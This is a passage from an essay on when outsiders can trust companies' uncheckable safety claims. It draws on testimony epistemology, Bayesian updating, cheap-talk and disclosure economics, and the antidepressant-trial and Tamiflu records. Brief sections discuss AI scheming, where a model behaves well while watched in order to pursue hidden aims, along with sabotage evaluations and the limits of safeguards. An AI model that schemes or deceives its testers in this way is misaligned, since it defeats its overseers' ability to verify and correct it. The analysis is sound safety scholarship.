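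Secrecy most weakens what a novice can learn from the arguments. Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't judge whether an expert's premises are true. But the novice can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which is a modest sign of greater expertise. This sign becomes misleading if only one side has the data. The company can answer any criticism by saying that its internal tests covered the point, and the critic can't rebut tests she hasn't seen, so she may lose the debate even if she is the better scientist. The company's replies are still some evidence of expertise when they contain reasoning that the critic can examine.

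Agreement from other experts helps only if they could have disagreed. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add nothing to his own word. He shows that the same is true of supporters who follow the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as they are just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. Suppose ten analysts read a developer's public summary and all conclude that its model is safe. If none of them has seen the underlying evidence or tested the model, they would probably have reached the same conclusion from a misleading summary. Their agreement may show that the summary is coherent, but it adds little to the developer's word about the facts.

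Credentials are still fairly reliable when the evidence is secret, because a university or professional body can certify a toxicologist without seeing her employer's files. They show that she can do good work, but not whether she had enough time to test this product or whether her managers published what she found.

Outsiders can often learn about a speaker's interests from public accounts and contracts, and Goldman considers interests among the easiest things for a novice to discover. When a maker vouches for its own product, this evidence nearly always counts against the maker. Comparing the maker with an outside critic helps only if the critic has less at stake. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its results to attract funding. Even experts from different organisations may then repeat the same mistake.

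Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, the public can recognise her expertise without learning astronomy. This works even if she never publishes her methods, so in principle a secretive company could earn trust in the same way.

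But claims about rare disasters hardly ever become checkable like this. If a company says that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is negligible when it is really 1%, it still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one and having a record that looks perfect. A new product also has no record of its own. Companies can build a more informative record by making smaller predictions that outsiders can check within months, such as how many incidents of a certain kind will occur or what score an independent laboratory will get when it repeats a test.

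### Reasons to doubt a maker

In philosophy, a defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Goldman gives the example of a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to someone nearby describe the passing traffic. He is justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The defeaters for a company's safety claim are usually less decisive.

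Financial interest is the most familiar source of bias. Goldman cites a 1999 study, by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Readers could therefore partly predict an analysis's conclusion from its funder, though this doesn't show that any particular company-funded analysis was wrong.

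Selective reporting could produce such a gap even if every published analysis were accurate. If both kinds of analysis really came out unfavourable 38% of the time, the companies would have had to hide about nine in ten of their unfavourable results to bring the published share down to 5%. That seems like too many for hiding to be the whole explanation. Companies may also have commissioned analyses of drugs that already looked like good value, or chosen comparisons that favoured them. A reader of the published analyses can't tell how much each of these contributed. There is more reason to doubt a claim that rests on unpublished evidence, because the reader can't even compare the results with those of other funders.

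A company's interests can also give it a reason to be truthful. An aircraft maker loses customers when its planes crash, so it has a strong reason to find faults early. This incentive is strongest when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to the product, and much weaker when the harm appears decades later, as with many cancers, or falls on people who never bought the product. A company that makes a false claim in such cases may face no penalty, and anyone who knows this has less reason to believe the claim.

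Past errors are harder to interpret. Anthropic's revised rating of the weapons risk was evidence both that its assurances can be wrong and that it will publicly correct them. At least one developer has also revised its answer when reviewers questioned it. A company that never corrects itself may be unusually accurate, or it may not be looking for mistakes or admitting to them. Outsiders could judge better if they knew who found each error and how long it took. They have some reason to trust a company's next claim if its own routine checks caught a mistake within a week, and reason to doubt it if a customer or journalist found the mistake after a year.

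Hardwig adds to the list experts who lie, protect their colleagues, or refuse to admit a mistake because it would damage their standing. He thinks laypeople have more reason than fellow experts to raise such personal objections. Experts can often examine the argument instead. When the evidence is secret, outside experts can't do this either, so it is reasonable for them to ask about motives too.

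### Who speaks for a company

Accounts of testimony usually describe one person talking to another, but a company's safety claim has no single speaker. Engineers run the tests, analysts interpret them, managers choose what to include, and lawyers and press officers settle the wording. Large scientific projects raise a similar problem. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* reports that six people who never met in person wrote the paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves, on behalf of a far larger group. Readers of such a paper trust an organisation and its credentials rather than individuals.

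A company can make an assertion through an authorised spokesperson, or by having several people agree on a text. It can also assert something that none of these people believes. Lackey, who has written a book on the epistemology of groups, describes a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is harmful but, because of the money at stake, agree on an official position that it isn't. Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to treat as its view. If they were right, the company would believe that smoking isn't harmful, and wouldn't be lying when it said so. Lackey considers this result absurd, which seems right.

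However, people can make false claims sincerely. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, adapt Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother whose grandson visits her in good health. She knows he is well because she has just seen him, and she tells her friends so. But if he were ill, her relatives would tell her he was fine to spare her, and she would sincerely repeat this to her friends. A chief executive can be in the grandmother's position if her staff soften bad news before it reaches her. Outsiders can then learn very little about the product from her sincerity.

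The more useful question is therefore whether the company would have made a different statement if its testers had found something bad. That depends on how information moves through the company, including whether testers can report to someone other than the manager whose bonus depends on the launch, whether anyone has the authority to stop publication, and whether the people who write the claim know what other teams are doing. Anthropic's February analysis left out the unfiltered platforms, which could have happened without anyone being dishonest.

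### Whether a hearer can know more than the speaker

Many philosophers have thought that testimony only passes knowledge along, so nobody can learn a fact from a speaker who doesn't know it. On this view, a press officer who doesn't understand a safety claim, or doesn't believe it, couldn't give anyone knowledge of it.

Lackey challenged this view with the example of a creationist schoolteacher. The teacher's school requires her to teach evolution, so she prepares accurate lessons from reliable sources, but she doesn't believe them. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know facts that she doesn't know. Critics replied that somebody earlier in the chain, such as the biologists who wrote her sources, did know these facts. Peter Graham then imagined a creationist teacher who finds a new fossil on a school trip and correctly tells the class that the creature lived there millions of years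 ago. Nobody knew that fact before the pupils did. Defenders of the older view can still say that everything needed for the knowledge was already in the chain, in the teacher's training and in other people's knowledge of fossils.

Under this weaker principle, it doesn't matter whether the press officer believes the claim, as long as her statement reliably reflects what competent testers found. Hardwig makes the related point that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If nobody at a company has good enough grounds for a claim, outsiders can't come to know it from the company's word, however confidently the company asserts it. For example, Anthropic has only indirect evidence about whether its model is deceiving its testers, so anyone relying on the company's word can have no better grounds.

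Sometimes the hearer has the evidence that the speaker lacks. In another of Graham's cases, Susan sees a woman knock over a statue in a library and tells Bill by telephone that it was Judy. She is right, but she doesn't know that it was Judy, because Judy's twin Trudy also works there and Susan couldn't have told them apart. Bill was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash, so when Susan tells him it was Judy, he knows that it was. A hospital could be in Bill's position. Suppose a developer's evidence can't rule out that its model would misuse an internet connection, but the hospital knows that its copy has none. The hospital might then know that the model is safe for its own use, even though the developer doesn't know that it is safe in general.

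### True beliefs that could easily have been false

Suppose someone reaches into a box of thermometers and happens to pick the only one that works. All the others are stuck at 98°F. She takes her temperature, and the thermometer correctly reads 98°F. Goldman, who invented the case, thinks she doesn't know her temperature, because she could easily have picked a broken thermometer and believed the same thing whatever her temperature was. Many philosophers agree that a true belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have formed a false one in the same way. One reason for this requirement is that people want to know whom and what to rely on next time, and a method that was right only by luck is a poor guide.

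Lackey gives an example that resembles a maker vouching for its own product. Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while out boating. She did see one, she is good at recognising whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her and none to doubt her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business, and she would have told him that she saw an orca even if she hadn't. Lackey argues that Phil doesn't know that there was an orca, even though his belief is true and comes from someone who knows. A company that would have called its product safe whatever its tests had shown leaves its customers in Phil's position. Its statement has the same fault as a test that a claim would have passed even if it were false.

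The condition includes the word "easily" because almost any company would lie under some imaginable pressure, just as almost any thermometer would fail if someone hit it with a hammer. The condition rules out knowledge only if the company could have made the false claim in circumstances much like the actual ones. There is no exact rule for how similar the circumstances have to be, and philosophers disagree about particular cases. Gilbert Harman described a woman who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, unaware that everyone else has heard a false denial on television. Harman thought the denial deprived her of knowledge, but William Lycan thought she knew.

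Phil can't find out whether he knows about the orca by examining his own reasons, because the answer depends on what Jill would have said. A buyer who trusts an honest company may likewise know that its product is safe without being able to show it. This may be enough for her, but a regulator has to justify its decisions to other people, so it needs evidence about how the company behaves when its test results are bad.

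### When a maker's word is enough

A maker's word can give a hearer knowledge of a true safety claim, even if she hasn't seen the evidence, provided that an insider has adequate evidence and the maker would probably have said something else if that evidence had been bad. This excludes some claims about what an AI model would do when nobody is testing it, because adequate evidence for them can't exist at present. The hearer also needs some reason to think that the maker is reliable on this subject, and an answer to any serious doubt she is aware of, especially about the maker's interest in the sale.

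It helps if someone who knows the facts would speak up if a claim were false. Sanford Goldberg describes a man called Frank who empties the milk carton every morning but puts it back in the fridge. One day he forgets to empty it, and a guest who has seen the carton tells her son that there is milk. Frank is in the kitchen and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. Goldberg argues that the boy can know there is milk because Frank would have corrected a mistake, even though the boy doesn't know this. Employees with access to the full evidence can do the same for the public if they understand it and can object without losing their jobs. The silence of the Anthropic employees who can read the unredacted risk reports supports the company's safety claims only if enough of them read closely and would feel able to complain.

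The kettle buyer easily meets these conditions. Engineers understand kettles, a dangerous kettle would soon injure people, and the manufacturer would suffer for it. A reader of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 could plausibly know, on the company's word, how often the model succeeded at the hidden side tasks. The staff who ran the evaluation could count the successes, and a false figure would have had to get past colleagues and an outside reviewer. It is much harder for the reader to know that the overall risk of sabotage is "very low". Anthropic bases that rating partly on judgments it admits are uncertain, and if the rating is wrong, years may pass before anyone finds out.

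## How much should an uncheckable assurance change one's mind?

Hearing a safety claim may give a person reason to think it more probable, even if she can't know that it's true. If she hasn't seen the maker's evidence, she can weigh only the fact that the maker made the claim. How much more probable the claim becomes depends on how often the maker would have said the same thing about an unsafe product.

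### Updating on the claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. A person who receives some evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false:

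new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose a hospital manager is considering an AI system and, from experience with similar ones, puts the probability that it is safe at 0.8. She thinks the developer would call it safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.6 if it weren't. The developer says it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, so the odds rise from 4 to about 6.3 and the probability to about 0.864.

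These invented figures could arise if the developer's tests came out clean for 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and the developer said "safe" after every clean result and half of the bad ones. It would then say "safe" for 95% of safe systems (90% plus half of the remaining 10%) and 60% of unsafe ones (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). An employee who saw a clean result could multiply the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and reach a probability of about 0.95. The manager reaches only 0.864 because she can't tell whether the claim followed a clean result or a bad one.

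If the developer never said "safe" after a bad result, the manager could also reach 0.95 without seeing any records. If it always said "safe", she should stay at 0.8. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally probable whatever the truth is. An assurance that a company would give regardless of the truth is therefore neutral.

With the original figures, a refusal to call the system safe should worry the manager much more than the claim reassures her. The developer withholds the claim from 5% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of one eighth, so a refusal would lower her probability that the system is safe from 0.8 to one third. People should therefore notice when an expected assurance is missing, even though they learn little from receiving one.

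Suppose the developer has called the system safe, and a reviewer examines the full evidence in confidence and agrees. If the reviewer would agree with probability 0.9 when the system is safe and 0.3 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of safety rise to 19 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.864 to 0.95. But if the developer chose which evidence to show, the probability of agreement when the system is unsafe might be 0.75. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the probability of safety would rise only to about 0.884. The reviewer may be just as honest and skilled, but agreement is weaker evidence because the developer could withhold whatever would have changed the verdict.

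The manager has to estimate the reviewer's figures for systems that the developer has already called safe. Some unsafe systems will have passed because the developer's tests were faulty, and the same faults may mislead the reviewer. If she uses the rate at which reviewers catch unsafe systems in general, she will count some of the evidence twice.

### Talk that costs nothing

The developer's likelihood ratio depends on its reasons for telling the truth. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that cheap talk always has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing only its own part. If the speaker always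 wants the listener to do the same thing, such as buy, the only kind of equilibrium is a babbling one. If the word "safe" persuaded buyers, makers of unsafe products would use it too, and buyers would stop being persuaded by it.

Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such a speaker tells the listener only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

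A simple case shows why the ranges have to be broad. Suppose a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator wants to treat the system according to its true level, but the developer wants the regulator to treat it as 0.1 safer than it is. The developer can't credibly report an exact level, because if the regulator believed such reports, a developer with a system at 0.5 would report 0.6. But it can credibly report whether the level is above or below 0.3. The regulator then treats a system in the lower range as 0.15 and one in the upper range as 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A developer whose system is at 0.25 would like the regulator to treat it as 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports the lower range.

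In this model, a developer that wants to exaggerate by only 0.02 can credibly distinguish up to five ranges, while one that wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more can't distinguish any. So a coarse rating such as "low" or "very low" may be more believable than an exact figure from the same company. This requires that the company would also suffer if the regulator became much too relaxed, which gives it a reason to limit its exaggeration that a company wanting the best possible rating whatever the truth doesn't have.

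Even a seller who only wants a sale can sometimes be believed about which product is better. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which the customer buys. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer might similarly be credible about which of its two models is safer, although not about whether either is safe enough. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because a seller who earned slightly more on one product would be tempted to recommend it.

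### Liability, reputation and repeated dealing

Few real assurances are pure cheap talk, meaning talk that carries no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most economic models of communication at two extremes. In one, people can lie freely, and in the other, they can withhold information but can't lie. A safety claim usually falls between these extremes, because a company can lie but may be penalized for it.

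Legal liability is the most direct cost of lying. Suppose a false claim would earn a company $10 million and a court would fine it $50 million if the truth came out. Lying then loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. A larger fine can make up for a lower chance of exposure, but no company can pay more than it owns, so fines do much less to discourage lies about disasters that would bankrupt the company anyway. Courts also need a definite claim to judge, so a company risks more by saying "we ran this filter on all traffic" than by saying the danger is "very low". Readers therefore have better reason to rely on the specific statement.

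A supplier that relies on repeat business can lose money by lying even if no court punishes it. If a group of hospitals spends $5 million a year with a supplier and would stay away for ten years after discovering a lie, the supplier stands to lose $50 million in sales. Damage to its reputation extends the loss to customers who only heard about the lie. The prospect of these losses restrains the supplier only if it cares about later years, and restrains it least when it believes that a single launch will decide whether it survives.

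In the hospital example, such penalties make the developer less likely to say "safe" after a bad result. But penalties for lying can raise the manager's probability that the system is safe only to about 0.95, because 20% of unsafe systems get clean results and the developer honestly calls them safe. Raising it further requires better tests. The developer has a reason to improve its tests if the law makes it pay for harm even after an honest mistake, but not if the law punishes only deliberate lies.

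### How silence becomes the worst news

A different argument applies if a company can't misstate its evidence but can decide whether to show it. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom separately concluded in 1981 that, under certain conditions, such a company will show everything. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but can't falsify any of it. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever is withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything.

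Economists call this result unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the others average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 can then do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the students who are still silent average 2.45, so those above 2.45 also have a reason to reveal their grades. The process continues until employers treat silence as a grade of 2.0.

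To prove this in general, suppose that some students with different grades stay silent. Employers treat each of them as having the group's average grade, but the best student in the group is above that average, so she would gain by revealing her grade. A silent group is therefore stable only if everyone in it has the lowest possible grade.

Applied to safety, this would mean that a buyer should assume the worst about any test results a company withholds. That is too harsh for most real cases, because it holds only if disclosure is free, the audience knows the evidence exists, and everyone agrees on what counts as good news. The last condition matters because a company may not know what its audience wants, a problem that *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. For instance, a result showing that a model refuses many borderline medical questions might please a school and put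 off a hospital.

### When disclosure is costly

Disclosure can cost a company money by helping its competitors, and it can harm the public by helping criminals. To see how this changes the inference, suppose that product quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that buyers pay what they think a product is worth, and that disclosing the evidence costs an amount *c*. If all companies with products below some level *T* stay silent, buyers value those products at their average, *T*/2. A company whose product is exactly at *T* gets *T*/2 by staying silent and *T* − *c* by disclosing. It is indifferent when these are equal, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

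If disclosure costs 0.1, only sellers whose products are worth less than 0.2 stay silent, and buyers value those products at 0.1. If it costs 0.3, sellers whose products are worth up to 0.6 stay silent, and buyers value those products at 0.3. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, and buyers learn nothing from silence. So when disclosure is moderately costly, silence is still bad news, but buyers no longer have reason to assume the worst.

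This model fits cases where everyone knows the evidence exists. Smith cites research on public companies that often redact parts of the contracts they have to file with the US financial regulator. Investors know that the company has the full contract, so the likely explanation for a redaction is that disclosure would hurt the business. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers who could make verifiable announcements disclose only some of what they know.

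### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Companies also withhold information whose release would not harm their business. To explain this, Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, supposed that a manager may have no information to disclose and no way to prove that. A silent company might then be hiding bad evidence, or it might never have collected any evidence. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, sellers with bad enough evidence can hide among those who have none.

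Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a company has evidence of its product's quality with probability one half. Companies with evidence disclose it if the quality is above some level *T*. Two kinds of company stay silent:

- Companies without evidence make up 1/2 of all companies, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Companies with evidence of quality below *T* make up *T*/2 of all companies, and their average quality is *T*/2.

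The average quality of all the silent companies is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + *T*/2 × *T*/2) / (1/2 + *T*/2) = (1 + *T*²) / (2 + 2*T*)

A company exactly at *T* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this average has to equal *T*. That gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Buyers should therefore expect silent companies to have an average quality of 0.41, which is below the overall average of 0.5 but far above the worst possible value. About 29% of the silent companies are withholding what they know.

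Doubt about whether evidence exists protects a silent company, and the protection grows quickly with the doubt. By the same calculation, if *p* is the probability that a company has no evidence, buyers should treat silence as √*p*/(1 + √*p*), and the share of silent companies that are hiding bad evidence is 1 − √*p*.

| Chance that the company has no evidence | How buyers should read silence | Share of silent companies hiding bad evidence |
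|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | All |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |

An outsider can therefore learn a lot from a list of the tests that a company has run, even without the results. She is near the top of the table if she knows that the company tested a model for a danger and published nothing, and further down if she doesn't know whether it ran the test. A public register of trials serves a similar purpose in medicine, where researchers have often left unfavourable trials unpublished. A company that would rather not find out about a danger can also gain by never running the test, since it can then truthfully say that it has no evidence. Requiring companies to run certain tests removes that excuse.

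Repeated dealing can also make silence less suspicious. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, describes companies that hide good news along with bad so that people will read less into their silence. A developer could do this openly by announcing in advance that it will never publish results on a certain subject. Readers would learn nothing from the missing results, because good ones would be missing too. But they would have to trust the developer to keep to the rule when it has good news it wants to publish.

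### How people read silence in practice

In the models, buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in laboratory experiments. One player had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a second player then had to act. The first players mostly revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the second players were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback on how their choices had turned out.

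The players who withheld information seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked participants what they expected the others to do, the first players' predictions were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Withholding bad news worked, so unravelling stopped partway.

The earlier example with quality from 0 to 1 shows how the error sustains itself. Suppose disclosure is free and everyone knows the company has evidence, but buyers wrongly take silence to mean a quality of 0.3. Every company with a product below 0.3 will then stay silent, and these products average 0.15, half of what buyers assume. If buyers learn from this and lower their estimate to 0.15, the companies between 0.15 and 0.3 start to disclose, and the average of the silent ones falls to 0.075. The new estimate is again too high, so buyers need several rounds of feedback to catch up.

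People who judge safety claims rarely get such feedback. Players in the game could learn within minutes what the others had withheld, but someone who reads a redacted safety report may never find out what was redacted. If the laboratory results carry over, the public is probably too trusting when safety evidence is missing. Regulators and professional buyers may do better because they see many reports. The lesson for policymakers, according to VoxEU, is to help customers "understand the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by requiring a plain statement such as "the company tested for this and chose not to publish the result".

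The theory also fails in the other direction. Smith cites a 2020 study of company forecasts, by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that managers announce bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. Those models assume that managers care only about the immediate share price, but managers may also fear lawsuits for hiding a problem or want people to believe them next time. The simplest models wouldn't predict Anthropic's decision to raise its own rating of the weapons risk.

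### When a company gives a reason for redacting

Whether a redaction should make a reader suspicious depends on how often a company with reassuring evidence would have made the same redaction. Suppose a reader thinks the evidence behind a blacked-out passage has a 0.8 probability of being reassuring. The invented figures below show how the company's reason for the redaction affects her conclusion.

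| Reason for the redaction | Chance of redaction if the evidence is worrying | Chance of redaction if it is reassuring | Probability that it is reassuring, after seeing the redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No good reason | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Trade secret | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Could help someone make a weapon | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

If a company has a strong public-safety reason for redacting a passage, the redaction should barely change the reader's mind. The company would have withheld the passage whatever it showed, so the reader has no reason to suspect the company or to assume that the passage supports its claim.

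The reason has to be true to have this effect. If readers forgive any redaction labelled "trade secret", companies with worrying results will use that label, and readers will have less reason to forgive it. This is Dye's problem applied to excuses instead of missing evidence. The label is especially easy to abuse because it is the hardest for outsiders to check. A reviewer can reduce suspicion considerably by reading the redacted passage and confirming that the stated reason is true, even without giving an opinion on whether the system is safe.

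Withholding evidence to prevent misuse can also be a warning. Smith notes that the simple model of costly disclosure is commonly criticized for assuming that the cost is the same whatever the evidence shows. For dangerous abilities the cost clearly varies, because a transcript in which a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon is more dangerous to publish than one in which it gives useless ones. If a company withholds a transcript because the model's answers would help an attacker, the reader learns that the model can give such answers. She learns much less if the company withholds only the questions, because testers' questions can be hazardous even when the model fails to answer them.

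### How strong a safety case would have to be

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used likelihood ratios to estimate how hard it would be to show that a future AI system is safe if it outperforms top human experts at virtually any task a person can do remotely. His main concern is scheming, in which a model behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue hidden aims later. He suggests an acceptable limit of a 0.25% chance, over a developer's entire existence, that its systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

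Greenblatt starts out thinking that scheming is fairly likely. He gives perhaps a 15% chance that evidence about a model's design and behaviour would all turn out well. If it did, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming to about 3%. Lowering it further to 0.25% would take another argument with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. The developer might argue that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. But Greenblatt sees a 40% chance that safeguards could not reduce the risk even tenfold without being so expensive that the developer could no longer compete.

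The estimate treats scheming as certain to end in catastrophe unless the developer can show otherwise. This probably overstates the danger, since a scheming model might fail. The estimate also leaves out other risks that must fit within the same 0.25%, such as model theft, so the true requirement could be higher or lower. Greenblatt adds that convincing outsiders is harder than having enough evidence, because a case that others can audit must set out every step without important errors.

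As he acknowledges, the answer depends heavily on one's initial probability. Someone who begins with a 5% chance of catastrophe needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 21 to 1 to get down to 0.25%. Someone who begins at 20%, the hospital manager's initial probability that her system was unsafe, needs about 100 to 1. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on all the evidence in a safety case and still disagree about whether it is strong enough.

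In the hospital example, the developer's word and the fully informed reviewer's agreement had a combined likelihood ratio of 4.75. That reduced the chance that the system was unsafe from 20% to 5%, but it is far short of 100. To reach 100 with the same reviewer, a developer that calls 95% of safe systems safe would have to call fewer than 3% of unsafe ones safe. Three more equally good reviewers would also be enough if their mistakes were independent, but reviewers who all read the same file from the same developer are likely to miss the same things.

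## What came out when safety evidence was opened to everyone?

Evidence that a company has kept to itself sometimes becomes public years later, through a lawsuit, a freedom of information request or a change of policy. Outsiders can then compare what the company said with what its records show. Most of the well-documented cases come from medicine, where companies test drugs on patients, send the results to a regulator, and have much control over which results are published in journals. Some of these cases are mainly about how well a drug works, which also matters for safety because a drug whose benefit is exaggerated may not be worth its risks.

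### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must say beforehand how it will measure and analyse the results, then report them by those methods and hand over the raw data. Doctors, however, mostly learn about trials from journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal articles for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, some through colleagues who had used freedom of information law, and looked for a journal article on each. When they couldn't find one, they wrote to the company.

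They found no publication for 23 of the trials (31%), which involved 3,449 patients. Whether and how a trial was published depended heavily on its result.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

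Someone who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA judged only 51% to be positive. Journals presented 11 trials as positive against the FDA's judgment. In each, the drug had failed on the measure the trial was designed to test, but the article highlighted a more favourable result. Nine of these articles left out the failed measure. Overall, the drugs' advantage over a placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

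The drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues counted every trial, so selective publication had made a real benefit look larger than it was. They couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. Either way, readers would have been misled, even if nobody had intended it.

Rules on openness have since become stricter, with requirements to register trials publicly from 2005 and a US law of 2007 that made companies report their results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 unfavourable trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect roughly halved.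 However, none of the five unfavourable trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, appeared in a journal. The improvement fits the idea that the rules worked, but four drugs are a small sample, and the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them easier to publish.

Selective reporting extends beyond antidepressants. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples from 40 conditions, involving around 50 treatments.

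### Tamiflu

In 2004 and 2005, governments that feared a bird flu pandemic began to stockpile Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an influenza drug made by Roche. The United States had bought nearly $1.5 billion worth by 2009. The UK spent £424 million on it between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). Governments spent this much because they expected the drug to keep people out of hospital and save lives, not just shorten a bout of flu by a few hours.

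*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of these expectations to a single 2003 paper. In it, Laurent Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials sponsored by Roche, only two of which had been published, and reported that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by 59% and chest infections needing antibiotics by 55%. Roche funded the analysis and employed some of its authors.

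According to the National Audit Office, a British Cabinet Office paper had said there was no published evidence that antiviral drugs reduced deaths from influenza. The government's scientific advisers still recommended planning for a 40–50% reduction in both deaths and hospital admissions, basing the figure for deaths on unpublished evidence.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had accepted the Kaiser result in 2006. *Multisystem failure* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014) recounts that in 2009 a reader pointed out that most of the trials were unpublished. Cochrane's reviewers asked Kaiser and colleagues for the data, but they said they didn't have it and referred the reviewers to Roche. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have prevented the reviewers from disclosing the data or the agreement's existence, and the reviewers refused to sign.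 In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to release the full study reports within days, but it sent only 3,195 pages, and none of the reports was complete.

A clinical study report is a company's own account of a trial and can run to thousands of pages. It includes the trial plan, the analysis plan and detailed results, so it shows much more than a journal article. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments checked how often different documents gave complete information on 12 important items, such as the main outcome and side effects. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that full study reports did so for 90% of the items, compared with 46% for journal articles.

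Doshi and colleagues list the reasons Roche gave for withholding the rest: another team was already doing a similar analysis, the company had to protect patients' privacy and its intellectual property, some of the reviewers lacked independence, and the reviewers already had everything they needed. Roche also said that judging medicines was the job of regulators. But the European regulator didn't have complete reports for at least 15 of the trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. The reviewers could answer some of Roche's reasons without seeing the missing pages. For example, they pointed out that a trial's protocol contains no private patient data. Roche released 77 full reports in 2013, after the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published Roche's correspondence with the reviewers.

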